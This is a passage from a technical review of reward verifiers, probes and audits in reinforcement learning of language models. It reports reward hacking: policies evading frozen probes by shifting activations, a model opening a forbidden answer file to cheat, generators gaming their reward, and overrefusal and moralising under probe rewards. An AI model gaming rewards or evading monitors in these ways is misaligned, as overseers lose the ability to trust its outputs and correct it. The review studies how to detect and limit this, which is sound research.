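
*R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains. In the noisy setting, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones.*

The abstract's R² of 97 to 99% therefore applies to exact labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest student. But a plain logarithm fitted that student almost as well as the proposed formula (0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The difference between the logarithm and the formula was statistically significant only for the two larger students. The experiment is good evidence that the returns from labels shrink quickly,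 but weaker evidence for the square root.

It doesn't confirm the numerical ceiling either, because the constants a and b were free to take any value. The 11% in the worked example applies to the theorem's ceiling and may not match the improvement in a real system. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy. They tested best-of-n sampling and a method that gives more weight to high-scoring responses in a fixed sample. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write, and a fixed sample wouldn't contain them.

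The theorem also assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, without any information about the rewards. A team that relabels during training breaks this assumption, because the new pairs come from the policy's current outputs, which depend on earlier labels. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Even in their simple model, choosing comparisons as the results come in can help a great deal. With exact labels, 10,000 comparisons are enough for a knockout tournament among 10,001 responses, and the winner is the best of them, on average about 3.85σ above the mean. If the comparisons are chosen in advance, the same number of labels is enough to rank only 141 responses, the best of which averages 2.6σ above the mean. The theorem therefore casts doubt on whether a larger fixed set of labels will prevent overoptimisation, but not on the value of collecting new ones.

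### Do probes survive being used as rewards?

With a probe, the policy could also raise its score without changing its text, by representing the text differently so that the probe no longer detects the problem. How easily this happens depends on how training uses the probe.

If the probe's score is used only as a reward, no gradient passes through it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If developers also let the gradient pass through the score, training can directly adjust the policy's weights so that the same text produces different activations and a higher score. Even without that gradient, training changes the weights, so the activations may drift.

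Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, which guards against both problems because a given text always gets the same score. Illegible or vague text gets a low reward, which also limits the policy's ability to find strange wording that the probe scores highly.

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes would also work on the trained policy's own activations, which would remove the need to run two models after training. The probes chose among 32 interventions per flagged claim, once using the frozen copy's activations and once using the policy's. The shares of errors corrected and retracted were essentially the same, and they conclude that the probes rank interventions similarly with either set of activations.

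The result fits that conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because it comes from one training run and depends only on which attempt the probes chose. Since choosing among 32 attempts adds almost nothing after training, a probe that ranked them poorly could have produced nearly the same result. Comparing both sets of scores directly across all 32 attempts would be more informative.

Prasad and colleagues argue that in their experiment it was easier for the policy to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, but they consider it plausible that this would change "with further optimization".

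### Frozen probes and refitted probes

In a frozen copy, both the probe and the model it reads stay fixed, whereas a frozen probe is a fixed classifier that may read the changing policy. Several experiments from late 2026 test frozen probes, and some compare them with refitted probes, which are retrained on the changed activations.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) measured how reinforcement learning affects a probe that is not part of the reward. In the main task, a model is given a list of facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion follows. The answer "derivable" earned partial reward even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earned nothing unless a program accepted a full list of everything that did follow. In some runs, the policy learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

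Before training, a linear probe was fitted to the starting model's activations to distinguish derivable from underivable problems. It was then applied unchanged to ten policies that had collapsed in this way. The probe still generally ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the underivable problems' scores had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe now labelled 55–98% of them derivable. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, the same cutoff still gave 91–99.6% accuracy.

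A probe used as a GRPO reward could remain useful after such a shift, because the reward depends on the order and spacing of scores, but a probe that flags claims above a fixed threshold could fail badly. Prasad and colleagues' classification probe uses a fixed threshold and reads the trained policy's activations in the finished system. It held up reasonably well, as 85% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

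The experiment on problems in Datalog, a logic language, can't show whether a probe still works when a policy is optimised against it, because changing the probe's score would not have increased the policy's reward. Bottman and Oblomkov kept their probe fixed. For refitted probes, they rely on other work, including Nabi's finding that GRPO preserves a refitted probe's accuracy while rotating its direction.

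Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used probes in the reward in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, a Qwen model had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating, and the policy solved 96–98% of the problems without cheating. In the other experiment, a probe's score was the entire reward and was meant to discourage harmful answers.

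| Experiment | Role of the probe in training | Original probe afterwards | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, collapsed runs | None | AUC 0.92–0.99 | – |
| Forbidden file | Reward only | 87–90% accuracy | 97–98% |
| Forbidden file | Gradient through the score | 57% accuracy | 97–98% |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | AUC 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmful answers | Gradient through the score | AUC 0.58–0.64 | AUC 0.84–0.86 |

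*Before training, the original probes had an accuracy of 98% in the forbidden-file experiment and an AUC of 0.87 in the harmful-answers experiment. Accuracy gives equal weight to both classes.*

Using the probe only as a reward did little damage to it. Backpropagating through the probe made it nearly useless within 150 updates in the first experiment and much worse within 50 in the second. In a longer run, its AUC for harmful answers dropped to 0.30, so it usually scored a harmful answer as safer than a safe one. But a refitted linear probe could still recover the information from the activations.

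*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar contrast for harmful answers. The policy evaded a frozen probe by shifting its activations across the probe's boundary. When the researchers kept updating the probe, or refitted it from scratch after every update, the probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees and the harmful signal remained linearly readable.

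### What these tests leave out

Fel and colleagues tested the original and refitted probes by running each version of the policy on fixed sets of text. The starting model wrote the text for the forbidden-file experiment, and the text for the other experiment came from an existing dataset. These tests show whether training changed the activations, but not whether the probe judges the policy's new answers correctly. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the policy would pass such a test perfectly after any amount of training, because neither the text nor the activations would change.

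The policy can still exploit such a probe through what it writes. Using a frozen copy as the judge, Fel and colleagues reduced the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the policies also refused 14–20% of safe requests. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. The probe correctly scored these as harmless, but they were useless as answers.

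Factual rewards may be harder to protect, because a harmful answer is usually recognisable from its text, while a false claim can look exactly like a true one. Suppose the policy replaces its claim about the Lena with the claim that Lake Baikal drains through the Selenga, which actually flows into the lake. If the frozen copy rates this as plausible, the new claim would receive a high reward, and training would favour more errors of that kind.

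Refitting the probe on old labels wouldn't help if none of them covered the Selenga. The teacher verifier would have to label what the policy writes now.

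## How can the original verifier be kept in use at low cost?

After distilling the teacher verifier, a team can still use it to check a small share of the policy's outputs during training. The team can use the teacher's verdicts to measure the distilled verifier's error, overrule it on doubtful samples, retrain it, or correct the policy's updates directly.

### Random audits

An audit runs the teacher on a random sample of the policy's current outputs. The distilled verifier has already scored all the outputs, so the team can combine the two sets of scores:

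corrected mean = mean distilled score on all samples + mean of (teacher score − distilled score) on audited samples

Suppose the distilled verifier's scores average 0.80 over thousands of samples. On 200 audited samples, the original verifier averages 0.71 and the distilled verifier 0.79. The corrected mean is 0.80 + (0.71 − 0.79), or 0.72. If the per-sample differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is 0.35/√200, or about 0.025, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.05. The 0.08 gap exceeds this margin, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

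Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a small set of trusted labels to measure how a model's errors distort an estimate, then adjusts for the distortion. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general form with a weight λ:

estimate = λ × mean distilled score on unaudited samples + mean of (teacher score − λ × distilled score) on audited samples

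For any fixed λ, this estimate is correct on average however biased the distilled verifier is, because the bias enters the two terms with opposite signs and cancels. Setting λ to 1 gives essentially the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the distilled verifier. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, because the original method can give a wider margin of error than the trusted labels alone when predictions are poor.

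The distilled scores improve precision only modestly in this example. If both verifiers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.45, the figures above imply a correlation of 0.70. The 200 teacher scores alone would then give a margin of 0.062, compared with 0.049 for the simple correction and 0.045 with the best λ. When distilled scores are plentiful, using the best λ multiplies the variance of the teacher-only estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation.

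That correlation may fall as the policy learns to exploit the distilled verifier. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of trusted labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions carry no information. Audits sized using the correlation measured before training may therefore be too small later.

Auditing a small share of samples with the original verifier is cheap. At the 90-fold price ratio reported by Prasad and colleagues, running the distilled verifier on every sample costs 1.1% as much as running the original on every sample. Auditing 2% of the samples with the original brings the total to about 3%. A run the size of Li and colleagues' would need about 4,240 audits, which would cost $424 at ten cents each. At 512 responses per step, collecting 200 audits takes about 20 steps.

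But an audit doesn't correct the reward by itself. GRPO compares answers within a group, so subtracting 0.08 from every score has no effect. The team needs to find where the overrating occurs, for example by measuring the gap separately for answers with exact figures, or for the top-scoring answers that training favours most.

Small audits also miss rare faults. If one response in 1,000 exploits a weakness, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. If training spreads the fault to one response in 20, the same audit should include about ten. An audit of any size will miss errors that the teacher accepts.

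### Sending uncertain samples to the teacher

A team can send the teacher the samples that the distilled verifier is unsure about, instead of choosing samples at random. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes this kind of routing for training on preferences. A small model predicts how much better one response is than another and estimates its own uncertainty. The training program uses that prediction unless the uncertainty is above a threshold, in which case a strong language model compares the two responses instead. The program then calculates the advantages from the combined results. A tool-grounded teacher could take the place of the strong language model.

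Routing 10% of samples to the original verifier would cost about 11% as much as checking them all. Unlike an audit, routing changes the rewards of the checked samples. It may also help when the policy starts writing about unfamiliar subjects, if the uncertainty estimate rises for inputs unlike the training data.

Routing only uncertain claims to the original verifier misses errors that the distilled verifier shares with the policy, because the distilled verifier is confident about them. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the distilled verifier differed from the original on only 60, all of them false claims that the policy was confident about. If the distilled verifier is confident about them too, routing could send 200 other claims to the original verifier without changing any verdicts. A random sample of 200 claims would include about 12 of the 60.

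Teams therefore still need random audits alongside routing, and they must keep the two kinds of sample separate when calculating the gap. Suppose the distilled verifier has low confidence on 10% of samples and scores them 0.20 too high on average, while it scores the rest 0.05 too high. The true average gap is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.065. If the teacher checks 200 low-confidence samples and 90 of the others, averaging all the differences together gives about 0.15, more than twice the true gap. Weighting each group's average gap by the group's share of all samples corrects this.

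Another option is to send only the highest-scoring samples to the original verifier. R2E-Gym's combined verifier does something similar when it keeps the best-rated patches and then ranks them by test results. This can catch confident errors, because a false claim tends to raise an answer's score when the learned verifier rates it as very likely true. Checking the best of every eight answers would cost about 14% as much as checking all of them. However, the second-best answer could contain the same error and would keep its score because it isn't checked.

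### Learning when to pay for a check

A verifier can also learn from experience which checks are worth running. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Screenshots often don't show whether such an agent has succeeded, because the evidence may be inside a saved file.

In VeriCUA, a small judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, then lists conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is failure if any condition is violated and success if all are satisfied. If none is violated but some are unresolved, a second model opens the relevant programs and files and reports what it finds. The judge can request at most two of these inspections.

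In one example, the task was to add notes to every slide. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. VeriCUA requested a check for any slide without notes and stopped when the inspection found one.

The judge first learned from successful examples by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. It then trained by reinforcement learning, using correct verdicts from a program that checks the actual outcome. Skipping an inspection increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. Failing to reach a verdict received the lowest reward.

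| Judge | Desktop tasks | Mobile tasks | Web tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| 1 billion parameters, untrained | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

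*Agreement with the actual outcome. All training used desktop tasks.*

The trained 4-billion-parameter judge also used 48–60% fewer inspection tokens than GPT-5.4. Its lead in agreement is negligible on desktop tasks, and the mobile and web tests contain only 100 attempts each. It is still wrong on more than a third of web tasks, which is a high error rate for a reward signal.

Wang, Lu and their co-workers then used VeriCUA's verdicts to train an agent. They report that this raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts by 3.2 percentage points overall and by 5.4 points on tasks that use several applications, which the agent had not trained on. These gains are nine tasks out of 280 and four out of 74.

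This approach partly addresses the flaw in routing by uncertainty. The judge receives a larger penalty for being wrong when it hasn't inspected anything, so it can learn that certain tasks need an inspection even when the screenshots look convincing. But the judge doesn't change while the agent trains, so the agent could still learn to leave a screen that leads the judge to stop early.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to fact-checking. Its 8-billion-parameter model decides at each step whether to search, open a page or give a verdict, and can make at most 30 tool calls. The model first learned from 4,361 examples in which GPT-5.1 had reviewed another model's steps, then by reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that it didn't yet judge reliably. The correct verdicts came from three public datasets.

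A correct verdict earns 1 point, and an attempt can earn up to 0.15 more for using few tool calls. Attempts with three calls or fewer earn no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for giving up immediately. For longer attempts, the bonus halves for every two calls beyond the number used in the shortest correct attempt. If that attempt took five calls, five or six calls earn the full bonus, seven or eight earn half, and nine or ten earn a quarter.

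OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy and 63.3% macro-F1 across six benchmarks, the highest averages among the methods compared. The benchmarks test individual claims, so these results don't measure how well it would work as a reward. It may also need too many tool calls for that use. At four calls per claim, a response with 23 claims would need 92 calls, four times VeriScore's 23 searches. OpenFC is therefore better suited to be the teacher than the student.

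### Retraining on the policy's current outputs

The team can also pause policy training, have the teacher label some of the policy's latest outputs, retrain the distilled verifier on those labels, and then resume.

Updating the reward model costs less than the initial distillation if the new labels only supplement the old ones. At the prices assumed earlier, 2,000 new labels cost $200 and retraining costs $500. Scoring a response with the reward model instead of the teacher saves $0.099, so the $700 update pays for itself after about 7,100 responses, or 14 of Li and colleagues' training steps.

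Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how best to repeat the process. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they used it to compare pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the resulting labels, and then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against the smaller model.

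The best approach was to keep all the labels from earlier rounds and restart the policy from its original weights each round. Using only the newest labels worked less well, as did sampling from all rounds to keep the training set the same size. Keeping all the labels needs no extra calls to the teacher, only a longer training run for the reward model.

Restarting the policy takes more work, because the team has to generate and score its outputs again. But policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from overoptimisation. One of these overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

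In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. These models are very small by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger ones.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step. The policies solved mathematics problems, and the reward model had the reference answer in its input. A rule-based program called Math-Verify also compared answers with the reference. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. It missed the rest mostly because it couldn't parse their format.

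Cooper therefore builds its training pairs from answers that Math-Verify accepts. At each step, a language model turns an accepted answer into a wrong one, which Math-Verify must reject. The reward model then learns to score the accepted answer above the wrong one. Using the policy's rejected answers as wrong examples would have introduced many false labels, since 28% of the answers that Math-Verify rejected in the test were correct.

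| Reward during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.6% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% |
| Reward model updated by Cooper | 58.0% |

*Results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged here over the paper's five benchmarks. The paper gives 38.9% for the fixed reward model, which doesn't match its own results for the separate benchmarks.*

With the fixed reward model, accuracy collapsed at around step 120 while the reward rose almost to its maximum. Updating the model prevented this. On a standard test of verifiers, which uses other models' answers, the fixed model had scored 89.4%, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. The test scores therefore gave little indication that the policy could exploit the fixed model.

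Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point, so using Math-Verify as the reward would have lost little. The method is more attractive when the trusted check is expensive to run. For factual claims, the teacher could confirm that Lake Baikal drains through the Angara, and a language model could then produce a false version by replacing the Angara with the Lena. Such invented errors may differ from the ones the policy makes, so the training data should also include false claims that the teacher finds in the policy's own outputs.

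A second model can also look for the distilled verifier's weaknesses before the policy finds them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to decide whether a document supports a claim, and a generator to write unsupported claims that are hard for the detector to catch. Training alternates between the two. The detector judges each claim ten times, and the generator's reward is the share of those judgments that are wrong, or zero if all ten are wrong.

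The generator soon learned to earn reward by writing claims that the document did support, which the detector rightly left unflagged. If the detector flagged such a claim once in ten tries, the generator's reward was 0.9. The detector would then have trained on true claims labelled as false.

Yang and colleagues added two tests to prevent this. To earn a reward, a response had to either omit the known correct answer to the question or mention a name that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then learned to refuse or write trivial answers, which also omit the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for both.

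The external ground truth comes from human labels in the detector's first training set, known answers to the questions, and the test for new names. After that, the loop needs no stronger model. The trained detectors reportedly match or beat much larger models on some tests. But the same base model plays both roles and also checks whether a response contains the correct answer in different words, so an error shared across all three uses could go undetected.

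If a team retrains the distilled verifier on its audit labels and then measures it on the same labels, the audited gap will be too small, because the verifier will look better on samples it has already seen. The team can set some labels aside for measurement, or it can use all of them for both purposes with the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023). This method trains several versions of the model, each without part of the labels, and measures each version's errors on the part it didn't see. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more precise than setting labels aside.

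### Correcting the policy's updates

The correction for the mean can also be applied to the policy's updates, so the policy can be trained towards the teacher's scores without retraining the distilled verifier. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for robots in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*. Real robot trials take many more resources than runs in a rough simulator.

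For a distilled verifier, the corrected update would be

g = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Tᵢ − Sᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ)

where the first sum covers all N responses and the second covers the n audited ones. Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the distilled verifier's and the teacher's scores for response yᵢ, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the change in the policy's weights that makes that response more likely. If the audited responses are a random sample, g equals on average the update that the teacher would give by scoring everything. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in each group, so the equality would no longer be exact there.

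The correction works even when the cheap signal is badly wrong, as long as it is related to the expensive one. The method estimates a weight for the cheap signal from the data, as *PPI++* does for λ, and that weight can be negative. In one robotics experiment, the method could still learn the task when the simulator's reward was the exact opposite of the real one.

Its weakness is noise, because with 512 responses and ten audits, each audited difference has 51 times as much weight as an ordinary score. The benefit again depends on the correlation ρ between the two signals. With the best weight, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of what the audited responses alone would give. If ρ is 0.80, the correlation between VeriFastScore and VeriScore, ten audited responses give the same variance as about 28 would alone. Matching 170 would require a ρ of about 0.97. These figures are rough because the correlation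 between updates can differ from the correlation between scores.

The gain can easily disappear. In a follow-up, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to PPO, a standard training algorithm. Simple adaptations lost the correlation or increased the variance by orders of magnitude, partly because a few expensive samples give a poor estimate of the weight. Their version tracks the uncertainty in this estimate and uses only the expensive data when the evidence for the correction is weak. It also accepts some bias to preserve the correlation.

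In simulated walking tasks, the new version did better than training on the expensive data alone in almost every setting and was never clearly worse. On the hardest task with the smallest budgets, it matched ordinary training that used 16 times as much expensive data. It also trained a real robot arm with only four episodes per update.

These results come from robotics, and a language model may not benefit as much. Pairing the two signals is easier with verifiers, because the teacher and the learned reward model can score the same response, whereas a robot and its simulator may diverge. But falling back on the teacher alone would leave only ten usable responses in a batch of 512. A team with so few audits might do better to pool them over many steps and use them for retraining.

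### When to stop training

A training run is still useful as long as the original verifier's estimated mean score keeps rising. This estimate is the distilled verifier's mean score minus the gap between the two verifiers, so the run should stop when the gap grows by more than the distilled score does. A widening gap alone isn't enough reason to stop, since even harmless random noise can widen it.

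| Audit | Distilled mean | Gap | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

*Invented figures, with the earlier worked example as the third audit.*

With 200 samples per audit and the same spread of differences as before, each corrected mean has a margin of 0.05, and the difference between two means has a margin of about 0.07. The fall from 0.72 to 0.70 could be chance, but the total fall to 0.64 probably isn't. A sensible rule would pause training at the fourth audit to check more samples and halt it at the fifth. The team would then return to the policy saved at the third audit, since Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimised policies are hard to repair, and retrain the distilled verifier.

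Frequent audits raise the risk of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent audits has a 5% chance of stopping a healthy run, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Requiring a second audit to confirm the fall reduces this risk with little extra computation.

The team should also check whether the distilled verifier still ranks answers to the same prompt correctly. The original verifier can score all eight answers to each of 25 prompts, which takes 200 checks and shows how well the two verifiers' scores correlate within each group. If that correlation is close to zero, the distilled scores give no useful training signal, even if the average gap between their scores is small. Checking whole groups measures the average gap less precisely than checking one answer from each of 200 prompts, because the distilled verifier tends to make similar errors on answers to the same prompt.

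*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a reward that should have failed such a check early. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. The correlation between this reward and correctness stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.02. Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%.

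The experiment is an extreme case, with one training run and a reward that never measured correctness. Responses were also limited to 256 tokens, so many may have ended before they reached the answer. But the experiment shows that the choice of what to audit matters. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The model's average true reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because giving no answer scored almost as well as guessing. An audit of 200 samples would probably have missed the change.

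A factual audit that measures only precision has the same weakness. The team should also record how many correct claims each answer contains and how often the policy declines to answer, and halt the run if either gets much worse.

The audit also should not rely on the features that the reward favours. Sahoo and Shenk also tried a warning score based on citations, jargon and length, but it rose almost to its maximum during training and stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The teacher is a better monitor because it has search results, but it also produced the distilled verifier's training labels, so the two may share some mistakes. Having people check a few dozen of the audited samples would give the team some chance of finding these shared mistakes.
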